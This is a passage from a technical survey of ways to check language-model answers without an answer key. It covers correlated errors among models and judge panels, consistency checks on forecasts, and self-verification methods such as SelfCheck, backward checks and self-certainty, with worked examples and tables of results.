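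On 330 problems from MATH-500, all 67 of Chen's models failed on the same 17 (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3%. Some of the 17 may be grading errors. If every model fails on 5.2% of problems, no vote among them can score above 94.8%, yet a vote of only four models in another study, described below, scored slightly higher, at 95.6%, on the full benchmark. That study's grader accepted mathematically equivalent answers, whereas Chen's matched the final answers that models put in a box, so it could have marked a correct answer in an unexpected form as wrong for every model.

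The format of a question also affects how often every model gets it wrong. For each of the 130 GPQA Diamond questions that Chen could compare, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions and asked for written answers, no model answered 10 of them (12.7%) correctly. That figure is less certain because five models graded the answers, but an increase makes sense, since with four options a large group of models will nearly always include one that guesses correctly.

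A panel of judges has the same difficulty. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. By the formula for correlated samples given earlier, nine such judges are worth

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. The vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best judge. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

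Verdicts were still more reliable when all nine judges agreed, which happened on 319 items. They were right on 90.9% of these, compared with 63.1% of the items on which anyone dissented. But if equally accurate judges had made independent errors, only about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong, rather than 9.1%. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree and used the majority opinion of 100 people as the answer key. Ambiguity can't fully explain the shared errors, because the nine judges again provided only as much information as two independent ones on RewardBench, which tests whether judges can choose the better of two responses and has a fixed answer key.

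Telling the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Judges from the same company were only slightly more alike than judges from different companies, and the most similar pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model.

### When a second model still helps

A second model helps most when it is about as accurate as the first and makes different mistakes. Chen formed every group of three from 15 models and found that the group's vote scored an average of 10 percentage points below its best member on a hard benchmark and 2 points below on an easier mixture. When Chen restricted the comparison to models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three samples from the best one by an average of 2.7 points. Errors correlated at 0.42 between different models, compared with 0.80 between repeated samples.

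Agreement between models is most clearly useful in mathematics, where wrong answers tend to differ from one another. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) asked four models from different companies to solve each problem once, without seeing each other's work.

| Benchmark | Unanimous answers that were right | Questions on which all four gave the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 100% | 0% |
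| MATH-500 | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 70.2% | 14.3% |

The four models were unanimous on 85% of MATH-500, so accepting only unanimous answers would exclude just 15% of its questions. On GPQA, the models were unanimous but wrong on only 3.0% of all questions because they were rarely unanimous. They all agreed on about 26 of the 198 questions, and six of those answers were wrong. Liu found that in such cases the models had made the same conventional assumption, for example by reporting a quantity of heat in the usual textbook unit when the question required another.

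The GPQA and MMLU-Pro results probably exaggerate the problem. The panel's vote scored only 45.8% on MMLU-Pro, but one of its members, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 85.0% alone on Chen's sample from the same benchmark. Something in Liu's prompts or grading evidently lowered the scores, and a fault that affected all four models similarly would look like a shared misconception. There is no such gap in the MATH-500 scores.

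Liu also compared panels of different models with repeated samples from one model, keeping the number of answers and the average accuracy equal. The panels scored 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points higher on AIME 2024, a difference of four or five problems, since the contest has only 30.

A second model can also read a solution and judge it. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* and found that filtering solutions through a judge from another family improved accuracy more than filtering through one from the same family. The benefit shrank as the two models' solutions became more alike, and it was largest in mathematics and logic. Stronger judges were more likely to accept wrong solutions from their own family. Family mattered more here than in the study by Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, perhaps because the models in that study judged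 fixed claims.

Whether two models share errors may depend more on how much they differ in capability than on whether they come from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared judges on RewardBench and found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one. By the formula, two judges that each err 10% of the time with a correlation of 0.42 make the same mistake 4.8% of the time. If the second judge errs 25% of the time but the correlation is 0.07, the rate is 3.4%. The weaker judge catches more of the first one's mistakes but also rejects more correct answers. This advantage may not hold on other tasks, because the leading models' errors were less distinctive on a second dataset, about the safety of responses.

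A more varied panel may also improve reliability by declining to answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared panels selected for diversity with other panels of similar ability. The diverse panels' votes gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 1.2 fewer right ones, and left 5.5 more questions without a majority.

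Disagreement can be useful even if the second model never solves the problem. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and measured how improbable that answer was under a second model. In their example, Llama-3-8B incorrectly gave 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and Qwen2.5-7B assigned that date a low probability. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, this signal separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The size of the accuracy gap between the two models had almost no relation to how well the signal worked on MMLU, so the second model didn't have to be much stronger.

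In a software project described in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a disagreement between two models revealed the first error that the project's checks had missed. One model had translated a piece of code incorrectly. When the developers later tried a second model to save money, its translation behaved differently. Two correct programs can also behave differently if the task allows it, so the developers still needed external checks to decide which translation was wrong.

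## Logical consistency across related questions compared with accuracy

A model that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere, but models with fewer contradictions aren't necessarily right more often. Forecasting is a good way to test whether they are, because the answers are unknown when the model makes its forecasts and can be checked a few months later.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the checks of Fluri and colleagues and compared the results with real outcomes. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles. All the events were later than the tested models' training data. They generated related questions, such as whether two of the events would both happen, and asked the models each one separately.

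They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

### Measuring a contradiction by the profit it allows

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6, and has to trade at those prices. A trader can sell the forecaster a 50-cent ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and a 60-cent ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. The trader collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever happens. This riskless profit is called arbitrage, and it is possible only if the probabilities contradict each other.

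At fixed prices the trader could repeat this forever, so Paleka and colleagues imagine a market whose prices move as the trader bets. Moving the probability of what actually happens from $p_0$ to $p'$ earns $\ln(p'/p_0)$, which is a loss if the trader moved it down. The size of a contradiction is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee. For an event with forecast $a$ and its opposite with forecast $b$, it is

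$$V = -2\ln\!\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right).$$

For prices of 0.5 and 0.6, the two square roots are 0.447 and 0.548. They add up to 0.995, so $V$ is about 0.01. The trader earns this amount by moving the prices to 0.45 and 0.55, which add up to 1. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.1065 on the first price and gains 0.1167 on the second. If it doesn't, the trader gains 0.0962 on the first and loses 0.0861 on the second.

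A set of forecasts fails a check if $V$ is at least 0.01. The same gap gives a larger $V$ when forecasts are near 0 or 1. For example, forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but their $V$ is 0.057. Every check yields a profit in the same unit, so the results can be added across checks.

The table lists the ten checks. Each correlation is between a forecaster's average violation and its Brier score, so a positive figure means that forecasters with larger violations tended to be less accurate. The last column gives the result for a forecaster that answers 50% to every question.

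| Check | Rule for events P and Q | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions | Does "always 50%" pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and not-P add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | yes |
| Paraphrase | two wordings of P get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 | yes |
| Consequence | if P implies Q, P is no likelier than Q | 0.51 | 0.21 | yes |
| And-or | P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "both" | 0.20 | 0.02 | yes |
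| And | "both" is no likelier than P or Q alone, and at least P + Q − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 | yes |
| Or | "P or Q" is at least as likely as each, and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 | yes |
| But | "P or Q" equals P plus "Q without P" | 0.20 | 0.63 | no |
| Conditional | P times "Q if P" equals "both" | 0.92 | 0.71 | no |
| Chained conditional | the same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | no |
| Expected evidence | P equals the average of "P if Q" and "P if not Q", weighted by the chance of Q | 0.20 | −0.11 | yes |
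| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 | no |

Only one correlation is above 0.9, the conditional check's 0.92 on questions from the forecasting sites, although the paper's introduction mentions correlations that high for "some" checks. A second way of scoring violations, based on a statistical test, gave 0.87 for the conditional check and 0.85 for all ten checks together.

Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can pass several checks by answering 50% every time. It would pass seven of the ten. On the news questions, the three checks it fails have the three highest correlations. Checks seem most informative when a forecaster can't pass them by hedging, though the "but" check was a weak signal on the other questions.

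The evidence comes from eight models from 2024, most tested both with and without chain-of-thought, giving at most 15 forecasters. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.6, and a measured correlation of 0.92 is compatible with a true value from about 0.77 to 0.97. The researchers left out forecasters that scored worse than 0.25, the score for always predicting 50%, because very bad forecasters would have made the correlation look stronger. The results therefore apply only to forecasters that beat that score.

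Part of the correlation exists because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate. The same forecasters' error rates on the knowledge test MMLU had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores. The ten checks together correlated somewhat more strongly with the Brier scores, without using any answer key.

All these figures compare whole forecasters, so they don't show whether a model's forecasts are more accurate when they pass the checks. Even OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check on more than half of the pairs.

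### Newer models and stock returns

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found an equally strong relationship in forecasts of stock returns. They showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, and asked about each event in a separate conversation. They then used a linear program to calculate, from all 14 forecasts together, the largest profit per dollar staked that a trader could guarantee.

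In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges, a total of 0.7833, but gave 0.8167 to the combined range. A trader who buys a third of a ticket on each separate range and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range makes 0.011 whatever the stock does.

Average profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models' rankings on the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.91. The models included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the relationship is not limited to 2024 models.

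The link between consistency and accuracy may be weaker on other subjects. The next day's stock return is close to unpredictable, so a model gains little from knowing more, and assigning careless probabilities is one of the few ways it can do worse than other models. Differences in knowledge should matter more on questions about elections or science. Some of the models may also have seen the actual returns in training, which would improve their accuracy without showing any skill at forecasting.

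Repeated sampling would not have revealed these contradictions. GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models, gave the same answer in all five runs on 95% of the questions, but its answers to related questions still contradicted each other.

The measured consistency also depended heavily on how the researchers asked the questions. An irrelevant note in the prompt, such as someone's gut feeling that the probability is around 70%, could multiply GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence by ten. Putting all 14 questions in one prompt almost eliminated the incoherence. A model that answers the questions together can make its probabilities add up, whether or not they are good forecasts.

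*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) scored models on two simpler rules. A bitcoin price above $220,000 can't be more likely than one above $200,000, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 100%. Most of the models did extremely well on both, so these checks are no longer useful for ranking them.

### Forcing forecasts to be consistent

If consistent forecasters are more accurate, making a forecaster consistent might improve it. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini. Their program generated related questions, collected the model's forecasts for them, and replaced the original forecast with the one that the profit-seeking trader would have moved it to. These are the results on the news questions after four rounds:

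| Rule enforced | Average violation, all ten checks | Violation of the conditional rule | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.030 | 0.062 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.046 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.026 | 0.071 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.031 | 0.077 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.017 | 0.040 | 0.173 |

The program reduced violations of the rules it enforced. For example, enforcing negation cut the average violation of that rule from 0.036 to 0.004. But enforcing negation also more than doubled violations of the conditional rule, the best predictor of accuracy on the forecasting sites, and the Brier score got worse. Accuracy improved slightly in two of the four versions and fell in the other two, so the researchers conclude that enforcing consistency does not reliably improve accuracy or results on other checks.

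The trader's profit is guaranteed across the whole set of related forecasts, but the program keeps only one of them.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which making two forecasts consistent reduces their total error but makes one of them less accurate. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five, which is impossible because every win by five is also a win by one. The nearest consistent forecasts are 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, this repair reduces the total squared error from 0.040 to 0.025. But the first forecast was exactly right and is now off by five percentage points, so anyone who asked only about winning by at least one point gets a worse answer.

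Yuan and colleagues then found a way to improve consistency and accuracy together. They gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and asked it for forecasts on groups of related questions. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, read the forecasts together with GPT-5.1's reasoning and revised them. The researchers trained this second model on questions with known outcomes, penalising errors, contradictions and large departures from the original forecasts. They tested it on 1,587 later questions, and compared it with simpler methods:

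| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sum rules |
|---|---|---|
| Language model revises the forecasts without this training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Average ten runs of the original forecaster | −6.6% | −42% |
| Trained model revises the forecasts | −9.3% | −86% |

A lower Brier score is better, so the two methods that removed every contradiction were the least accurate of the four, and one of them was worse than doing nothing. Averaging ten runs improved accuracy more than either of them did, although it left over half of the contradictions.

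The trained model's improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7% without GPT-5.1's written reasoning, which helps determine which of the contradictory forecasts to change. The model is also trained on known outcomes, so the method isn't a purely internal check.

### Orders, maps and family trees

Some checks on facts and simple reasoning look for circles. If a model puts event A before B, B before C and C before A, no timeline can fit all three answers. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) had 12 models compare pairs of dates and the positions of pairs of American cities and states, with each pair given in both orders. They then found the ordering of the items that best fitted the answers and counted the answers that conflicted with it. The score is this count divided by the number of pairs. Each pair has two answers, so a score of 100% means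 that half of the answers conflict.

With three events and the circle above, the model gives six answers, and at least two of them conflict with whichever order is chosen, which gives a score of 67%. On three sets of 20 dates, GPT-4o scored between 1% and 14% and DeepSeek-R1 between 1% and 10%, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a much smaller model, scored between 56% and 84%.

The results for dates and places don't include accuracy figures alongside the consistency scores, so they don't show how closely the two are related. The researchers did turn some models' answers into maps of the United States. GPT-4o's map resembled the real one, while the map from Qwen2-7B, which was less consistent, looked almost random.

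A low score would not guarantee an accurate map. Longitudes in the United States are negative, and many models made mistakes with them when deciding which of two places lies further east. A model that always ignored the minus sign would reverse every east-west comparison. Its map would be an exact mirror image of the country and would still score zero.

The researchers used the same name for a different measure in two other tests. In one, the prompt described a fictional map. In the other, it gave ten relationships among 11 family members, and the model had to work out the rest. The prompt determines every answer, so any wrong answer contradicts it, and the inconsistency score is the error rate. On the family tree, the score was 2% for OpenAI's o4-mini, 14% for GPT-4o and 84% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

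A wrong answer to a well-posed mathematics problem always contradicts the problem's premises. But finding the contradiction requires working through the reasoning, which may be as hard as solving the problem.

Two models can avoid circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) equally often and still differ in accuracy. An earlier study, *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), asked ten models, all now old, to judge which of two summaries was more coherent. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B both avoided circular preferences in about 95% of groups of five summaries, but Mistral agreed with human judgments 64% of the time and Gemma 74%. When DeepSeek's chat model reasoned step by step, its rate of avoiding circular preferences fell from 93% to 79%, while its agreement with humans rose from 73% to 75%.

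Swapping the order of the two summaries was a better guide to accuracy. Liu and colleagues tried ten wordings of the prompt with each model, and the wordings that made its verdicts depend less on order generally also brought them closer to human judgments. This is partly guaranteed, because a model that changes its verdict after a swap must disagree with the human label in one of the two orders.

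### The same model as author and examiner

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) studies whether a model applies a concept the same way when it writes something and when it later judges it. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then answers it. In another, it gives an example of a concept, lists the example's attributes, and then judges whether the example has them. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the six-yard line of a football pitch, listed its attributes, and then denied that it had all of them.

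The study covered ten models and 491 concepts. To compare self-agreement with correctness, the researchers measured how often each model repeated medical mistakes from a collection confirmed by physicians. Models with higher self-agreement repeated more of the mistakes. An increase of 0.1 in self-agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was associated with roughly 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake, after adjusting for the models' scores on medical exam questions.

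Forecasting may show the opposite result because it involves a different kind of consistency. Lenient judging can make a model agree with its earlier work, but it can't make the model's probabilities add up. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their measure doesn't fully separate consistency from a habit of saying yes. The association also became much weaker when they removed a single test, in which the model writes a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then judges it. Incomplete advice is a common error in the medical collection, so a model that overlooks gaps would do badly at spotting the mistakes but score well on agreement.

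Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion, and the collection covers only selected mistakes. The comparison within each model is perhaps more useful. A model's agreement on a concept had no detectable relationship to how many mistakes it repeated on that concept (p = 0.66), so someone who had already chosen a model could not have used the score to decide which of its medical answers to trust.

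### Questions about pictures

Gu, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs*, developed a score for models that answer questions about images. The model first chooses among several options, and then judges each option separately as right or wrong. Let $P_{MC}(a)$ be the probability of option $a$ in the multiple-choice question and $P_{yes}(a)$ the probability that the model accepts it when asked about it alone. The score for a question is

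$$\max_a \sqrt{P_{MC}(a)\,\sqrt{P_{yes}(a)\,\min_{i\ne a}\bigl(1-P_{yes}(i)\bigr)}}.$$

Suppose a model chooses option B with probability 0.9 and accepts B with probability 0.8 when it is presented alone. If the model accepts each of the other options with probability 0.1 or less, the score is about 0.87. If it also accepts option C with probability 0.7, the score falls to 0.66, because B and C can't both be right.

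The researchers compared this score with accuracy for 11 open models on six sets of questions. The correlation was between 0.82 and 0.92 on four of the sets, but only 0.55 on ConBench and 0.54 on MMMU, which test knowledge and reasoning as well as perception. On MMMU, InternVL-3.0 was the second most accurate model but ranked seventh for consistency. LLaVA-1.6 was the least accurate but ranked third for consistency.

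The paper emphasises the consistency score's higher correlations, from 0.84 to 0.97, with a measure that combines ordinary accuracy with accuracy on the yes-or-no questions. Part of this correlation arises because the consistency score uses the same yes-or-no answers. The correlations with ordinary accuracy are the relevant ones for judging which model chooses the right option most often.

Gu and colleagues also used the method to select individual answers, accepting those the model favoured in both forms of the question. When a model's average score on a set was above 0.3, usually more than 80% of its accepted answers were right, but most of those models were more than 70% accurate on the set before selection. On MMMU, only two of the 11 models had an average above 0.3.

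### Ranking models and finding faults

A consistency score is most useful for choosing between forecasters when the outcomes are still years away. Paleka and colleagues prepared 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, and anyone can score a model on them today. The ranking depends on the quality of the checks, so it makes sense to prefer rules that a model can't pass just by being cautious or agreeable. It is also safer to test the score on similar questions with known answers, because the relationship between consistency and accuracy was reversed in the medical study.

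Paleka and colleagues warn that training a model to score well on the checks may make the score useless for ranking models by accuracy. GPT-4o-mini's forecasts became less accurate when the program enforced the negation rule. Any contradictions that remained after such training would still be errors.

A consistency score can help find faults even if it doesn't correlate with accuracy. An expert can start by checking the answers that contradict each other, though the remaining answers may also be wrong.

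## Experiments on models checking their own solutions

The checks so far compare a model's answers with one another, whereas in a self-check the model examines a single solution. Finding the area inside the curve $x^2 + y^2 = 6x$ is a short problem that shows how the main kinds of self-check work.

*SelfCheck* (Miao, Teh and Rainforth, 2023) gives an example of a model making a mistake while solving a longer problem. The model reached the equation $(x-3)^2 + y^2 = 9$, obtained by completing the square, which describes a circle of radius 3 and area $9\pi$. It then mistakenly wrote $(x-\tfrac32)^2 + y^2 = \tfrac94$, took the radius to be 3/2 and gave the area as $9\pi/4$. Everything after the mistake follows correctly from it.

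### Three checks on one wrong solution

SelfCheck redoes each step and compares the results, using four separate requests to the model. The first asks for the purpose of the step, which in this example is to complete the square. The second asks which earlier steps or facts the step relies on, here only the equation $x^2 + y^2 = 6x$. The third supplies just this information and asks the model to carry out the step. It leaves out the original step so that the model can't simply copy the mistake. The fourth asks whether the new result supports the original step, contradicts it or has no direct bearing on it. In the example, the model found a radius of 3, which contradicts the solution.

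If $c$ steps are contradicted and $u$ comparisons are inconclusive, the solution's score is

$$w = \frac{2}{1+e^{\,c+0.3u}}.$$

A solution with no failed steps scores 1, one contradiction lowers the score to 0.54, and two lower it to 0.24. Supported steps add nothing, so length alone doesn't raise the score.

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, check answers by working backward. They add the proposed answer to the problem, replace one of the original numbers with X and ask the model to find X. For example, suppose a problem asks for the area inside $x^2 + y^2 = 6x$ and the model answers $9\pi/4$. Replacing the 6 with X gives a circle of radius $|X|/2$ and area $\pi X^2/4$, so X must be 3 or −3. Neither matches the original 6, so the answer fails. The correct area, $9\pi$, gives back 6, although it also allows −6.

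Some numbers can't be recovered even from a right answer. In one of Weng and colleagues' problems, Dana works 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday, and the question is how much she earns at the weekend. Her Friday hours can't be worked out from her weekend earnings. Weng and colleagues' method therefore hides each number in turn, repeats the test several times and picks the candidate answer from which the model most often recovers the hidden numbers. It also has a model rewrite the question and answer as a statement, and the model can make mistakes in doing so. *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (2023) uses a fixed template instead.

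The simplest check is P(True), which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) measure in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They show the model a proposed answer followed by two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False", and read the probability it assigns to "(A)".

All three checks rely on the same model's knowledge of algebra. Suppose the model always completes the square by taking a quarter of the coefficient of $x$ instead of half. When it redoes the step, it gets 3/2 again and finds no contradiction. In the backward check, the same rule makes the radius X/4 and the area $\pi X^2/16$. Setting that area equal to $9\pi/4$ gives X = 6, which is the hidden number. The correct answer would fail this check because it gives X = 12. P(True) is unlikely to help either, since $9\pi/4$ is the answer this model would give.

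Substituting a point would still expose the mistake, because this check doesn't use the faulty rule. The point (6, 0) lies on the original curve, since substituting it gives 36 = 36, but in the model's equation for the circle it makes the left side 20.25 and the right side 2.25.

### How often the verdicts were right

Miao and colleagues compared several checks on 100 multiple-choice problems, with GPT-3.5 as both solver and checker. They scored each check by averaging the share of right solutions it accepted and the share of wrong ones it rejected, so guessing gives 50%.

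| Check | Score |
|---|---|
| Ask whether the whole solution is correct | 55.0% |
| Ask about each step in a single request | 57.2% |
| Find each step's purpose and sources, then look for errors | 63.1% |
| The same, with a worked example in the prompt | 64.2% |
| SelfCheck: find the purpose and sources, redo the step, compare | 66.7% |

Splitting the task into smaller requests helped most. The further gain from redoing a step instead of inspecting it was too small to be certain from a test of 100 problems.

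Raising the score a solution needed to pass increased precision (the share of accepted solutions that were correct) from 67.5% to 76.5% on GSM8K and from 34.6% to 50.8% on harder competition problems. Even at the strictest threshold, about half of the accepted solutions to the competition problems were wrong.

Miao and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 check solutions written by the stronger GPT-4. On 500 GSM8K problems, the system chose the right answer 88.1% of the time with GPT-3.5 as the checker and 86.9% with GPT-4 checking its own solutions. On competition problems, the figures were 48.9% with GPT-3.5 as the checker and 51.3% with GPT-4. A weaker checker can make up for its lower ability by making different mistakes from the solver's, but only if it can follow the solution.

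The backward check raised the accuracy of an early OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, from 60.8% to 65.1% on GSM8K. Majority voting alone reached 78.0%, and adding the backward check raised that to 78.3%, or about four more problems out of 1,319. An older model that solved 13.8% of the problems gained less than a tenth of a percentage point from the check. The check requires the model to recover a hidden number, which is itself a mathematics problem, so a model that can't solve the original will often fail at the reversed version too.

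Kadavath and colleagues had more success with P(True). Their largest model had 52 billion parameters, and its answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. Without examples of the task, however, P(True) stayed near 50% for most answers. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models than their own. On short-answer questions, models judged an answer more accurately after seeing five sampled answers, but those samples also gave them information about agreement between answers. In Ding's later comparison on GPQA, P(True) did no better than the agreement rate.

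### Confidence in the choice of words

A model's token probabilities provide another score without any extra request. Kang, Zhao and Song, in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, measure how far these probabilities are from an even spread. For a response of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, with $p_{ij}$ the probability of token $j$ at position $i$,

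$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\left(V\,p_{ij}\right).$$

With a vocabulary of only four tokens, a single position would score as follows:

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty |
|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.43 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.27 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 |

In the third row, the model gives two tokens equal probability, yet its score is about three times the score in the second row, where one token is clearly the most likely. The formula weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so the score mostly reflects how little probability the model gives to the unlikely ones. A model could give 3 and 4 equal probability as the next token in an equation and still score highly because it gives almost no probability to tokens that aren't digits.

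In Kang and colleagues' example, one sampled solution to $x^2 - 12x + 16 = 0$ wrongly factors the left side as $(x-4)(x-4)$ and has an average confidence score of 14.49. Another applies the quadratic formula, gets $6 \pm 2\sqrt5$ and scores 17.02. The score stayed nearly constant as responses grew longer, whereas the other confidence measures the researchers tried gave longer responses higher scores.

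On mathematics problems with definite answers, however, choosing the sample with the highest self-certainty was less accurate than majority voting. Kang and colleagues therefore combine the two by ranking $N$ samples by self-certainty and giving the sample at rank $r$ a weight of $(N-r+1)^p$. In one of their examples, someone buys 16 glasses at \$5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. The most confident of six samples gives \$12.50, the next two give \$64, and the last three give \$50. Majority voting would choose \$50, and self-certainty alone would choose \$12.50. With $p = 1$, the correct answer, \$64, wins with 5 + 4 = 9 votes, while \$12.50 gets 6 and \$50 gets 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.

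Kang and colleagues report that weighting votes by self-certainty, a measure of the model's confidence, consistently beat plain voting on reasoning tasks. Althoubi later tested seven other weighting schemes and found no reliable gain, so the benefit may depend on the model and the confidence measure. Kang and colleagues also prove that a small training step toward a token that is already probable enough raises the model's self-certainty, even if the token is wrong. This matters when developers use self-certainty as a training reward.

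### Units, limits and conservation laws

Physics offers checks that don't require redoing the whole solution. Suppose two weights with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ hang from a light string over a frictionless pulley. The heavier one descends with acceleration

$$a = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{m_1 + m_2}\,g,$$

but a model answers

$$a = \frac{m_1^2 - m_2^2}{m_1^2 + m_2^2}\,g.$$

The units are right, because the masses cancel. The limiting cases are right too, since the acceleration is zero for equal weights and $g$ if the lighter one has no mass. But the answer violates energy conservation. When the weights have moved a distance $h$, they have lost potential energy $(m_1-m_2)gh$ and gained kinetic energy $(m_1+m_2)ah$. With masses of 2 and 1, the loss is $gh$, but the gain at the model's acceleration of $0.6g$ is $1.8gh$.

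*CMPhysBench* (2025), a test of condensed matter physics, recommends building all three kinds of check into the way models generate solutions. These checks would probably miss many errors. A unit check can catch a bad conversion, but a solution that starts from the wrong law may still have correct units. *UGPhysics* (2025) manually examined 100 wrong answers by OpenAI's o1-mini and found that most came from flawed reasoning, missing knowledge or misapplied laws, whereas calculation is a major source of errors in mathematics. *PhysElite* (2026) divides errors on olympiad problems into six types, including misread set-ups, laws used outside their valid conditions and numerical slips.

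The rules can also be wrong. *Infinite Problem Generator* (2026) discards a generated problem if a mass or time isn't positive or if a friction coefficient is outside the range 0 to 1. Rubber on a dry surface can have a coefficient above 1, so the friction rule would reject some realistic problems.

In parts of theoretical physics that have no experimental data, physicists rely mainly on consistency checks. *DualityCert* (2026) implements four kinds of these checks in a program that tests proposed equivalences between quantum field theories. The program's results don't depend on a model's judgment, but this area of physics has no formal proof system, so passing the checks is evidence for a claim rather than proof. A model that revises its answer after failing a check may introduce new problems, so *Physics as the label for measuring and correcting materials reasoning* (2026) counts the violations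 that revisions add as well as those they remove.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, measured how well different checks select solutions to graduate and research-level problems from a collection called TPBench. Each model wrote 50 solutions per problem. In one method, it then graded its own distinct solutions ten times each. In another, it went through every step and, where possible, wrote a short program to recompute the step with SymPy, a software package for symbolic mathematics. Converted from percentages into problems solved, the results are:

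| Way of choosing a solution | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 problems | o4-mini-high, 25 problems | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 36 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, on average | 12.1 | 9.7 | 7.8 |
| Model grades its own solutions | 13 | 11 | 3 |
| Majority answer | 15 | 13 | 14 |
| Step check with SymPy | 16 | 14 | 18 |
| At least one of the 50 is right | 19 | 17 | 24 |

Self-grading did worse than majority voting for all three models, partly because Gao and colleagues merged equivalent solutions before grading, which discards how many samples reached each one. If 26 samples share the right answer and the other 24 are all wrong in different ways, the grader has to choose among 25 candidates, and a random choice is right 4% of the time. This may explain how Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 7.8 problems to 3.

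The step check did best despite having the same handicap. Gao and colleagues emphasise its result on the 11 hardest problems, where it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy to 54.5%, compared with 36.4% for voting. That is a difference of two problems, and across all 25 problems it led by only one. The step check had a clearer advantage with Gemini 2.0 Flash. On 20 difficult AIME problems, the step check and voting both scored 80% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, while self-grading scored 60%, below the 71.6% average for a single attempt.

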